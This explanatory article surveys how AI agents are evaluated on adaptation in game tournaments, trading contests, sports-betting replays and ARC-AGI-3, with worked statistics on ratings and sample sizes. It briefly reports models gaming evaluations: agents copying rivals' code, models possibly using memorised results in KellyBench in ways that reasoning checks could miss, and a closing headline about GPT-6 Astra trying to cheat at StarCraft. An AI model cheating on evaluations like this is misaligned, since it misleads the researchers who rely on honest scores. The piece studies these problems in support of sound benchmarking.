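RHAE also mostly leaves out risk. A fatal move counts as one action, like a safe one, although the entrant then needs more moves to restart and try again. DiG-bench, a collection of text games with hidden rules, gives entrants a limited number of lives. *Schema* reports that Astra, at medium effort, lost 34 lives with the paper's harness and 96 with a basic one. Where mistakes have serious consequences, that difference could matter more than the number of moves.

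## Opponents that change, and how far rankings can be trusted

An opponent that learns changes the conditions of a contest without the organiser having to schedule a change. The rules and the map may stay the same, but a move that won one round can lose the next because the opponent has learned to counter it. A score against such an opponent is relative to how well that opponent plays, unlike scores based on objectives in EBR-bench or moves in ARC-AGI-3, which need no opponent.

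Suppose an entrant and its rival each write a program, play 100 games, revise their programs and play again. The table shows how many games the entrant would win with each combination of original and revised programs.

| Entrant's program | Against the rival's first version | Against the rival's second version |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 60 | 30 |
| Second version | 75 | 45 |

The entrant's second version wins 15 more games than its first against either version of the rival. But the rival improved more, so the contest shows only that the entrant's wins fell from 60 to 45.

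*Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026), a paper on language-model agents in settings such as auctions, describes how a revision tested only against the newest opponents can look useful because it exploits a temporary weakness, even though it would lose to strategies from earlier rounds. An organiser therefore needs results against old opponents as well as new ones.

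### Iterated adaptation games

In *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) tested this situation with "iterated adaptation games", in which an agent meets the same opponent for several rounds and both may change their behaviour between rounds. The agents played RoboSumo, a game in which two simulated robots wrestle. The opponent grew stronger from one round to the next, and the agent had only the three episodes of each round to learn something useful for the next.

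Ordinary reinforcement learning needs far more experience than that. Al-Shedivat and colleagues instead used meta-learning, which also suited Lux AI Season 3. In training beforehand, the agent plays one version of its opponent, adjusts its weights slightly and then plays the next version. Training tunes the starting weights and the size of the adjustments to improve results against that next version. This works only if the current opponent's play contains some information about the next one. That is a reasonable assumption when an opponent learns gradually, but not when the organiser replaces it with an unrelated one.

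The meta-learning agents adapted better than agents using other methods when they had little experience to learn from. In a larger experiment, agents with different bodies, networks and learning methods competed over several generations, with losers removed and winners duplicated. The meta-learners did best there too.

### Tournaments between programs in CodeClash

In more recent contests, the models' weights usually stay fixed and the models rewrite programs instead. In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) ran 1,680 one-on-one tournaments between eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and o3. The six arenas included poker, a tank battle and Core War, in which small programs compete to disable each other in shared memory. Each tournament had 15 rounds, for a total of 25,200 rounds.

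At the start of each round, each model has up to 30 turns to edit its code. The two programs then play each other, usually 1,000 times, and the software copies the results and logs into both models' folders. Neither model has access to the other's code. The models keep no memory between rounds, so only the code, notes and logs in their folders carry over.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won more often as tournaments went on and GPT-5 won less often, but it is hard to tell from win rates whether the models improved. Every win for one model is a loss for another, so the average stays at 50% even if all the programs get better.

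Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. For o3, the figures were 65% and 26%. Yang, Lieret and colleagues conclude that models struggle to reconsider a failing strategy. These figures alone don't prove it, because a loss also suggests that the model is facing a strong opponent. If a program that never changes won 95% of its rounds against weak opponents, which made up 70% of its schedule, and 15% against strong ones, it would win 71% overall but only 25% of those after a loss.

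The models' behaviour between rounds is better evidence. The researchers had GPT-5 judge the models' actions and checked its judgements against human ones on a sample of 100 editing sessions. For every model except the two Claude Sonnets, the edits in more than 65% of rounds had no basis in the logs, tests or other output the model had seen. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in most rounds (56%). Models that seldom check why they lost or whether a change helped are unlikely to adapt reliably.

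### Pairing every version in CATArena

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures improvement by making programs from different rounds play each other. Its main test has four rounds and six tasks. Four tasks are games (Gomoku, Texas hold'em, chess and bridge), and the other two have no opponent and score how efficient the code is. After each round, an agent can read the match logs, the leaderboard and every other agent's program. Some agents simply copied a rival, which a later section discusses.

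One group consisted of six language models with the same minimal harness. Each model contributed four versions of its program, for a total of 24 per game. A program's overall score is its average win rate against the other 23, and the model's rate of improvement is the slope of the straight line that best fits its four scores. A slope of +0.05 means the win rate rose by about five percentage points per round. Because every version faces the same pool, a model that improves has a positive slope even if its rivals improve faster.

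Across the four games, 12 of the 24 slopes were positive, 10 were negative and 2 were zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro began Gomoku with a win rate of 25% against the other first-round programs and improved by about 16 points per round. No model in this group improved at chess, where Claude Sonnet 4 began at 90% but lost about six points per round. In a second group, of four commercial coding tools and the best minimal agent, 12 of 20 slopes were positive.

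When Fu and colleagues extended Gomoku and one of the coding tasks to seven rounds, most of the gains came before round four, and the later versions mostly levelled off.

### Human-written programs as a fixed standard

Progress is easier to see against an opponent that never changes. In CodeClash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not win a round against an expert's program. Yang, Lieret and colleagues also built two ladders of human-written programs, 58 for the game RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. A model played seven rounds against each program and moved up if it won most of them, including the last. No model finished either ladder. Most runs ended because the model lost the final round rather than the majority of rounds.

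Newer models have done better in a similar test. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents AAArena, which uses 12 games and 1,920 archived programs from an annual competition at Tsinghua University. Seven combinations of model and harness were tested. Each could play 128 matches against opponents of its choice, study the replays, and test its program 16 times against the full set of human programs. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, took first place in six games. None of the seven took first place in the other six games, most of which had longer rules.

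One of the other models, GLM-5.3, rose from 41st to second in Dorado, a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes. It first stopped sending several heroes to the same mine, where their yields aren't added together. It then concentrated upgrades on two heroes, which took it from 14th to third. Two other ideas dropped it to 46th and 43rd, and it went back to its best version before trying again. In three games chosen for a further test, GLM-5.3 did better with detailed replays than when it learned only whether it had won. More practice helped less. Tripling the number of matches and evaluations in four difficult games improved its best result in only two, and it didn't finish first in any of them.

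CodeClash and AAArena used different games, human programs and harnesses, so their results don't form a trend, although models seem to have improved a lot since CodeClash. Within AAArena, Opus 5.5 used Claude Code while the other models used Codex, so its lead may be partly due to the harness. The AAArena score is also based only on an entrant's best version, so failed experiments don't lower it, but lucky results can raise it. If an entrant submitted 16 equally good versions and each evaluation had some random error, the best result would on average be too high by about 1.8 standard deviations of that error.

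Researchers can also use a fixed opponent to test how much a model benefits from information about that opponent. *RevengeBench* (2026) gives a model five rounds, with 30 simulations each, to beat a program that stays the same. The model sees either no opponent code, a reconstruction of the code or the original. The condition with no code shows what the model can do with general coding skill and feedback from the games. But these fixed opponents don't respond to the entrant, so a good result doesn't show that the entrant could keep up with a rival that does.

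### From wins to ratings

Contest organisers often turn wins into ratings so that they can rank entrants with one number. Most use Elo ratings, which come from chess, or the closely related Bradley-Terry model. Both assume that each entrant has a single strength, and that only the difference between two strengths affects who wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ [1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400)]

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead raises the chance to 64%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. In CodeClash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is rated 1,389 overall and GPT-5 is rated 1,360, so the rating formula gives Claude a 54% chance of winning a tournament between them.

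Adding 100 points to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,389 in CodeClash can't be compared with one of 2,234 in AAArena. For the same reason, ratings may not change when all entrants improve equally. AAArena avoids this problem by keeping the human programs' ratings fixed during a run.

The traditional way to calculate ratings is to update them after every game, which makes the final ratings depend on the order of play. Fu and colleagues found that such ratings swung up and down during a 100-game poker tournament, so they used average win rates instead. CodeClash removes the effect of order by fitting all the ratings at once, choosing the values that make the observed wins most likely.

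### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Neither method can represent a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If A beats B in 70 of 100 games, B beats C in 70 and C beats A in 70, each entrant wins 100 of its 200 games. The fitted ratings are therefore equal, and the formula predicts a 50% chance in every pairing, which is off by 20 percentage points.

The ranking can then depend on who else enters. Suppose that someone submits an exact copy of B:

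| Entrant | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B's copy | Wins against C | Total of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70 | 70 | 30 | 170 |
| B | 30 | – | 50 | 70 | 150 |
| B's copy | 30 | 50 | – | 70 | 150 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 30 | – | 130 |

A now ranks first and C last, although neither has changed and C still beats A. The fitted ratings put A about 70 points ahead of C, which implies that A should win 60% of their games, but it wins only 30%.

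A full table of pairings shows the cycle. It also shows each entrant's worst matchup, which an average hides and which matters for robustness. For entrants that learn, the table should include earlier versions, as CATArena's does. Otherwise a program can appear to improve with every version even if its fourth version beats the third but loses to the first. For systems that improve programs automatically, *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) proposes adding past champions to the pool of opponents and giving more weight to the hardest ones.

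CATArena needs a large number of games. Its 24 programs form 276 pairs, so at 16 chess games per pair, one group of six models requires 4,416 games.

### How many games are enough

*A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) describes eleven language models playing a battle royale, a game that the last survivor wins. Liang works for OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many developers. The models played 30 games on the same map from random starting positions. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 games (43%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 won five, and three models won none.

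The usual margin of error for a win rate p over n independent games is:

Margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

For 13 wins in 30 games, this gives a margin of 18 percentage points either way. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from about 27% to 61%. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true win rate about 95% of the time.

Grok won 13 of the 30 games. Eleven equally good models would each win about 9% of games, so luck is a poor explanation for Grok's lead over the field. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6, which won 5, is less certain, because two equally good models would split 18 wins at least that unevenly about 10% of the time. The three scores of zero are only weak evidence that those models are worse than average, since a model with an average chance would win none of 30 games about 6% of the time.

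The calculation also assumes that the games were independent, but the models kept notes between them. A useful note written after game three could help a model in the next 27 games. Liang therefore observed only one learning history for each model, and would have to rerun the games with empty notes to find out whether the same model usually ranks first.

If games are independent and the true win rate is near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points after 100 games, 5 after 400 and 1 after 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many games. That is practical when programs play each other, but much less so when a language model has to choose every move.

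### Seeds, sides and repeated tournaments

An organiser can compare entrants more precisely, without running more games, by giving them the same random seeds. A random seed is a number that determines a game's chance events, such as the cards or the map. With paired seeds, entrants A and B face identical events, and the organiser compares their scores game by game. Suppose each entrant's score has a standard deviation of 10 points. With separate seeds, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 14.1. If sharing seeds gives the scores a correlation of 0.8, this falls to 6.3, and the organiser needs only a fifth as many games for the same precision.

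Swapping sides also removes the advantage of always playing the stronger side. If the first player wins 60% of games between equal players, an entrant that always starts will seem about 70 rating points stronger than it is. CATArena swaps colours in chess and Gomoku, and in bridge it repeats each deal with the sides exchanged.

Neither method deals with luck in the learning itself. A model may happen to write a good program in one tournament and a bad one in the next, and playing the finished programs more times won't show that. The organiser has to rerun the whole tournament, including the editing. CodeClash ran ten tournaments for each pair of models in each arena, and AAArena repeated each setting three times and reported the median. CATArena's main results come from a single run.

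CodeClash also shows how to report the uncertainty of a ranking. It redraws a sample of whole tournaments 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ranking each time. It samples whole tournaments because the rounds within each one depend on each other. On average, 98% of pairs of models keep the same order, but that figure includes easy comparisons, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Qwen3 Coder, which is 437 points behind. First place is less certain. The same model came top in 90% of the samples, or 84% with a second method that simulates new results from the fitted ratings.

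Resampling cannot show what would happen in other arenas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads overall but comes fourth in poker, so a different set of six games might have produced a different winner.

For CATArena, Fu and colleagues repeated the first two rounds four times and published how much each agent's rank varied. They call the rankings stable because most of the standard deviations are below one rank. But 52 of the 112 are one rank or more, and ranks drawn at random in a group of six would have a standard deviation of only about 1.7. Many neighbouring agents in such a table could easily swap places in another run.

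## Contests on real or replayed markets and sports

Some organisers have entrants trade or bet on real events, which change the conditions during the contest. A strategy that worked one week may fail the next because prices fall or a star player gets injured. These organisers accept that they can't rerun last month's stock market, as they could a tournament, to see how much of the ranking came from luck.

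Such shifts are realistic, and in a live contest nobody can leak them because they haven't happened yet. But the organiser lacks most of the control it would have over a rule change in a game. It can't choose how hard the shift will be, repeat it for a later entrant, or rerun the same weeks without it. Often it can't say exactly when the shift began, so it has no clear point from which to measure recovery.

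### Alpha Arena

In Alpha Arena, run by the US start-up Nof1, language models trade with real money. The first season gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for 17 days in October and November 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the harness sent each model fresh prices and account data every two or three minutes. The model could see its open positions and its plans for closing them, but not its past decisions or how they had turned out. Nof1 acknowledges that this limited the models' ability to adapt or learn from mistakes. Because the models kept so little information from one decision to the next, the season mostly tested how each model trades by default.

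Nof1 followed it with four stock-trading contests in late 2025. Business Standard reported on them in May 2026. Eight models took part, each with $10,000 per contest, and traded US technology stocks for two weeks. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), they actually traded tokens that track those stocks, and the contests ran in parallel under different conditions:

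- **Baseline:** no extra restrictions.
- **Defensive:** strict stop-losses, which close a position once it has lost a set amount.
- **Rivals visible:** each model could see the others' account values and ranks.
- **High leverage:** models could take positions much larger than their own capital.

Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the 32 accounts together lost about a third of the $320,000. Grok 4.20 had the best result, gaining 34.6% in the contest with visible rivals. Its return over all four contests was 12.1%, so it averaged less than 5% in the other three.

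Grok may have done better because it could see its rivals, but the evidence is weak. Running the contests over the same two weeks was a good choice because it lets readers compare how a model did in the same market with and without information about its rivals. But each model had only one account per contest, and Nof1 had seen rankings change from run to run in earlier trials. The information about rivals also differs from what a player learns about an opponent in chess or poker. Accounts of $10,000 are probably too small to move prices much, so a model can use a rival's rank mainly to judge whether it is behind and might want to take more risk.

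In the same contest, Grok made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. Every trade incurs costs, which add up. If each trade cost 0.05% of the account (an illustrative figure, not Alpha Arena's actual fee), 158 trades would use up about 8% of the money and 1,418 would use up about half. During development, Nof1 had found that its agents kept taking profits smaller than the fees.

Trading less isn't enough to win, though. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a six-week test of ten models on live currency markets. Qwen gained 9.9% with 500 to 800 trades, ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast, which made about 200. DeepSeek made more than 1,000 and came last, losing 15.1%.

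A second full season of Alpha Arena was in preparation in May 2026, with web search, more data and more reasoning time for the models. Sina reported that it had not started as of late November.

### Why a thousand trades may count as five

The trades in one account tend to succeed or fail together. If a model mostly buys technology stocks and the whole sector rises, most of its trades make money for the same reason. A standard formula estimates how many independent trades would carry as much information about the average result:

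Effective number of trades = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the actual number of trades and ρ is the average correlation between the results of any two. If ρ is 0.2, Grok's 158 trades are equivalent to 4.9 independent ones, and Qwen's 1,418 to 5.0. If ρ is 0.5, both are equivalent to about two. Additional trades add little evidence because they all share the same market.

Testing how an entrant copes with changing markets requires observing it in several kinds of market. All 32 stock accounts covered the same two weeks, so for this purpose the contests come close to a single observation, even if the individual trades were independent. The usual margin of error for repeated games would be far too small because it assumes independent results.

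The first season shows how easily luck can look like skill. By 27 October 2025, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, the blogger magnusross (2025) simulated a trader that traded at random, with leverage and frequency similar to the models'. It matched the best model's profit in about 10% of cases. Among six independent random traders, at least one would do that well about 47% of the time.

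After the market turned, Qwen finished up 22.3% and DeepSeek up 4.9%, while the other four models lost between 31% and 63%. How good each model looked depended on the day the contest ended.

Luck is less likely to explain a contest's median result than its best one. Business Standard reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 market contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two.

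### KellyBench

An organiser can also replay past events. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the London start-up General Reasoning had models bet throughout a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season.

On each of 120 matchdays, the model receives the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds. It can write code to predict the results, and it bets on who will win or the number of goals. The harness settles the bets and provides the new results and player statistics, which the model can use to update its predictions. The score for the season is the logarithm of the final bankroll divided by the starting one, so doubling the money and then halving it gives a score of zero.

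The name refers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes that make a bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run:

Share of bankroll to stake = [r × p − (1 − p)] ÷ r

In this formula, p is the probability of winning and r is the profit per pound staked. If a winning bet makes £2 profit for every £1 staked and has a 40% chance of winning, the formula gives a stake of 10% of the bankroll. If the true chance is only 30%, the result is negative and the right stake is nothing. A bettor that overestimates its chances will therefore stake money on bets it should have skipped.

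Conditions changed naturally in the football season. Luton Town had just been promoted and had no Premier League matches in the data, which began in 1993. In 22 of 25 attempts, the model had no general method for dealing with promoted teams. Matches also averaged 3.28 goals, compared with a historical average of 2.67.

One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 shows what adapting could look like. Its first program gave newly promoted Burnley a 40% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, when the bookmakers' odds implied 12.5%. Opus lost £28 of its £220 that day. It worked out what was wrong, rebuilt the program to rely more on the bookmakers' odds, and recovered from a low of £135 to finish at £219.

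The first version of the study had eight models with three attempts each. All eight lost money on average. Jacobs, in *Study finds even the best AI models lose money betting on soccer*, reports that the only profitable attempt was a 34% gain by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grady and colleagues later dropped three models, citing trouble completing the season, and gave the other five models five attempts each:

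| Model | Average return | Best attempt | Worst attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Three of the 25 attempts made a profit. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to breaking even in the first version and GPT-5.4 leads the second, but the difference between them is not statistically significant. GPT-5.4's best attempt gained 34%, helped by an £8.64 bet on Arsenal against Aston Villa that returned £86.40. If that bet had lost and everything else had stayed the same, the attempt would have lost 5%.

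Repeating the same season five times shows how much a model's play varies, but not how the model would do in a different season. Grady and colleagues accept that their significance tests may be too optimistic because every attempt used the same matches. Adding seasons would help, but one attempt with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000.

Attempts that kept adapting during the season lost 11.1% on average, while those that never adapted lost 70.0%. The gap may partly reflect differences between the models, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 adapted the most and were also better at managing their money. Opus's most profitable attempt used the same program all season.

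### When models may already know the results

Every tested model's training data extended past the end of the 2023–24 season, so the models may have read about the matches. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, but then decided that it had to rely on its prediction program instead.

Grady and colleagues blocked internet access, told the models to bet only according to a systematic strategy, and warned that any model that didn't would be banned and lose its bankroll. They also examined the models' reasoning and actions and saw no sign of cheating. They advise anyone else who runs the test to do the same and disqualify models that break the rule.

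These checks work best against obvious cheating, such as changing strategy to back a known winner. They could miss a model that remembered the season had unusually many goals and built a program that predicted fewer draws, because that would look like an ordinary statistical choice.

Grady and colleagues consider this unlikely at present, partly because the models did so badly. The losses make extensive cheating implausible, but a model could use a little hindsight and still lose money. The argument will no longer hold once a model makes a profit, since skill and memory could explain the profit equally well. The researchers plan to introduce a live version when models start to do well.

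### Live or replayed

Each design solves a problem that the other has:

| | Live contest | Replayed contest |
|---|---|---|
| Could entrants know the results? | No | Yes, if their training data covers the period |
| Can later models face the same events? | No | Yes |
| How long does it take? | As long as the events themselves | As long as the models need |
| How realistic are the trades or bets? | Real prices and delays, if real money is at stake | The organiser has to approximate them |

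The organiser of a live contest can still run several copies of each model at once. That would separate variation between copies of the same model from differences between models, though every copy would face the same market. Using several markets also helps, and *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a live benchmark that does so. But a financial crisis can hit many markets in the same week, so five markets don't necessarily provide five independent tests. Sports contests can also be live. Stair AI (2026) released results from a 39-day contest held around the World Cup.

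The choice between replayed and live contests matters when new models come out. OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the KellyBench losses are weak evidence of what the best current models could do. Running the newer models on the same season would allow a direct comparison, but they may know more about that season. In a live contest they would face different events, and a better result might only mean that the market was easier to profit from.

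### Baselines

A return is hard to interpret without knowing what an entrant could have earned with no skill at adapting. The simplest baseline is holding cash, which would have matched or beaten 26 of the 32 accounts in Alpha Arena's stock contests.

Betting almost nothing would also have beaten every model's average result in KellyBench. The rules require at least one bet per matchday but allow penny bets, so betting a penny on each of 120 matchdays would risk only £1.20, or about 0.5% of the £220 bankroll. This baseline is hard to beat because the bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so random bets would lose roughly 5% of the money staked. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage over the bookmakers and switched to penny bets for most of the season. This was arguably good adaptation, but it is barely rewarded in a contest scored only on profit.

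For stocks, an organiser also needs a baseline, such as an index or a portfolio that it buys and leaves alone. An entrant that gains 8% when the index gains 10% has mostly benefited from a rising market, but one that loses 5% when the index loses 20% may have handled a bad period well. If entrants use leverage, the organiser should also show the baseline with similar leverage. Sina lists buy-and-hold and a simple trend-following rule among the controls that Nof1 plans to add.

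A simple rule tests whether a model's extra reasoning is worth anything. In KellyBench, a football model based on a method published by Dixon and Coles in 1997 lost 15.4%, which was still better than three of the five language models. (The paper also claims that it beat all five, but its own figures contradict this.)

Grady and colleagues also recruited two people and gave each about a week to build a prediction model. One, who had two years' experience modelling football, gained 5.1%, while the other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. Both did better than every language model's average result, but each played only one season. The football modeller placed just 39 bets, and their own model's probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money on them.

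## Telling adaptation apart from search, preparation and rule-breaking

A model that remembers the results of a football season can appear to have learned to predict them. Similarly, an entrant in a game can earn a score that looks like adaptability by trying moves until something works, already knowing the tasks, following a strategy that its programmers wrote into the harness, or breaking the rules.

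### Exhaustive search

The first contest in the ARC series took place on Kaggle in 2020. The winning program scored about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this kind of search remained the dominant approach for three years.

Search also did well in the preview contest for ARC-AGI-3, which ran from 18 July to 19 August 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* says that teams competed to complete the most levels across three private games. The entry in third place used no trained model at all. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe how it works:

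1. **Simplify the picture.** The program divides the screen into patches of a single colour. It hides the status bar, because a changing step counter would make every turn look like a new position.
2. **Rank the patches.** In games that use clicks, a player can click any of 4,096 points. The program sorts the patches into five tiers by size, shape and colour, starting with those most likely to be buttons.
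3. **Keep a map.** It records each position it reaches and where each action led.
4. **Go to the nearest untried action.** If the current position has an untried action in the top tier, the program takes it. Otherwise it follows the shortest known route to a position that has one. When it runs out of these, it adds the next tier.

This procedure doesn't work out what the goal is, but it beat the best entry based on a language model, an agent called Fluxonian that used GPT-4.1. When Rudakov and colleagues limited their program to 4,000 moves per game, roughly what Fluxonian had used, it completed 10 levels of the private games. Fluxonian completed five, and a program that moved purely at random completed six. In full-length runs of up to 96,000 moves per game, the graph explorer completed a median of 16 levels. It completed only 12 in the official test because a bug stopped it from marking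 actions that reset the level as tried, so it sometimes kept choosing the same one.

The contest ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of moves to break ties. ARC Prize also calculated an efficiency score, which compares the moves used on each level with those of human players:

| Entry | Approach | Levels completed | Moves | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Guided random play | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
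| Blind Squirrel | Guided random play | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It (the graph explorer) | Guided random play | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Guided random play | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

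Ranking by efficiency would have moved Fluxonian up to second and the graph explorer down to sixth. Tomas Engine crashed often and completed only one level, but its efficiency score was slightly higher than that of the graph explorer, which completed 12. The games had eight to ten levels each. In a nine-level game, one level at full marks would be worth 1 ÷ 9 ÷ 3, or 3.7% of the total, so Tomas Engine probably completed its one level at human pace.

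StochasticGoose comes first on either measure. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded. This is a narrow kind of adaptation, because an agent can learn that a button does something without learning what it is for.

For the full benchmark, ARC Prize changed the scoring to penalize search much more heavily. Suppose people need 20 moves for a level and a searching program needs 2,000. In the preview, the program would have scored 1% for that level. Squaring the ratio would reduce this to 0.01%, but the full benchmark also stops a program once it has used five times the human move count. This program would be stopped after 100 moves and score nothing for that level or any later one. The new weights also reduce the reward for completing a single easy level. Tomas Engine's one level would now be worth at most about 0.7%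 if it was the first of nine.

An entrant can still search in its own copy of the game without using any moves. But it first has to learn the rules well enough to write an accurate copy, and learning the rules is a large part of what the contest tests.

An organiser can also choose games that defeat simple searches. Rudakov and colleagues expect their method to fail if the same action can have different results or if part of the position is hidden. ARC-AGI-3's games lack the first defence because they always respond to the same action in the same way. Lux AI Season 3 has hidden tiles and an opposing team, so a map of past moves and their results would be far less useful there.

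### Preparation for known tasks

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means building an entrant with knowledge of certain games and testing it on the same games. ARC Prize released an extreme example, a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from human players. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing for ARC-AGI-3 as a type of test. A developer might train a model on thousands of similar games, or write advice into the harness that is useful only for games like these. Keeping the test games secret prevents task-specific overfitting but not domain-specific overfitting.

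ARC Prize tested how far such preparation carries over. It hired researchers to build general harnesses, gave the researchers access to only three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and then ran the harnesses on the whole public set. One of them, the Duke harness, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

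*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen does not carry over to other games. The results on tr87 and bp35 only weakly support this, because neither was among the three games the builders were given. The results show that a harness can help enormously with one unfamiliar game and not at all with another. The 97.1% score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and send moves in the official format, so its failure on tr87 without the harness must have had another cause, such as lacking a good strategy.

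ARC Prize responded by splitting its leaderboard in two. The official leaderboard is for models not specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tests them on the semi-private games through a general-purpose API, with the same short prompt for every model and no tools. It compares this to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time. The community leaderboard accepts any harness, but the scores are self-reported and ARC Prize does not normally check them.

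The same technique can make an entrant ineligible for the official leaderboard in one year, when a harness supplies it, and be part of an eligible model in another. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the models, and gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Researchers first added this to GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model.

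The official leaderboard also can't show what a developer trained on. *Schema* lists the date at which each model's training data ends. Among the listed models whose data ends before ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best official score is GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Of the two models with later data, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. Their training data couldn't have included the private games, which have never been public, but it could have included material about the public games and how people play them. Both are also newer and stronger models in general, so their higher scores don't prove that such material helped.

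One way to tell adaptation from preparation is to test a model on unfamiliar games released after its training data ends. DiG-bench, a collection of text games with hidden rules, appeared in August 2026, four months after Astra's data ends. *Schema* reports that Astra, with a basic harness, won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum reasoning effort and 11 at medium effort. Preparation for ARC-AGI-3's coloured grids is unlikely to explain those wins, though OpenAI may have trained Astra on other games where the player has to discover the rules.

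### Strategy that people put in the harness

Unlike the official leaderboard, the Kaggle contest for ARC-AGI-3 allows and even expects domain-specific preparation, since competitors build their entrants specifically for these games. But they can't prepare for the particular games that are kept hidden. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists $850,000 in prizes, including $700,000 for the first eligible entrant to score 100%. The contest also set two interim deadlines, 30 June and 30 September 2026, with prizes for teams that had published their code by then.

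The three winners in June all used language models small enough to run on Kaggle's machines, but they differ in how much they leave to the model. ARC Prize describes them as follows:

- **The Duck**, from Tufa Labs, came first with Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from Alibaba. The harness turns the state of the game into Python variables, and the model writes code to examine them, takes an action and looks at the result. It can view the board as an image, as text or through a tool that picks out regions. When the context fills up, the harness deletes the oldest messages.
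- **Reki** came second with Google's Gemma-4-31B. The model sees pictures of recent positions and replies with what changed, a short plan and its next one to four actions. The harness updates a summary of what the model has learned about every ten steps. It also contains fixed rules for choosing clicks when the model has no usable answer or needs to explore.
- **forge**, by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, came third with the same model and a similar design. It can also generate several possible actions, score them and choose between them.

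Reki's rules for clicking contain human knowledge about games. They favour small shapes in rare colours that look like buttons, much as the graph explorer does. Under another rule, if clicking a type of object never changes anything, Reki avoids that type for the rest of the level. This second rule adapts to the game, but a programmer decided in advance what to detect and how to respond, and the language model plays no part.

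Tufa Labs left more to the model. The team reports that hand-made tools lowered its results and that its gains came from better models and from letting the model see images. Murad similarly reports that forge's best run had the extra machinery switched off. Both are competitors' reports on their own entries, and one best run is weak evidence, but elaborate harnesses don't seem to be why these entries won. ARC Prize's announcement ranked the three entries without giving their scores, so the ranking doesn't show how well any of them adapted.

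Organisers could measure how much the harness contributes by itself by replacing the language model with a program that chooses at random among the available actions. If an entrant scores 30% and its harness scores 20% with random choices, at least two-thirds of the entrant's score is possible without a model. Rudakov and colleagues ran a similar test when they added the parts of their graph explorer to a random player one at a time. Their design raised the number of private levels completed from six to ten without any model.

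The organiser should also try several models in the same harness. If a stronger model scores only slightly better, the harness probably accounts for most of the performance. Reki's features can all be switched on and off separately, which makes both kinds of test easy to run.

### Copying in StarSkirmish

In the StarSkirmish contest, language models write programs that play StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game in which two sides gather resources and build armies. According to Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft*, the contest's creator, Kai McPheeters, gives each model an hour to write a program in C++. The program plays on one of three maps and wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings.

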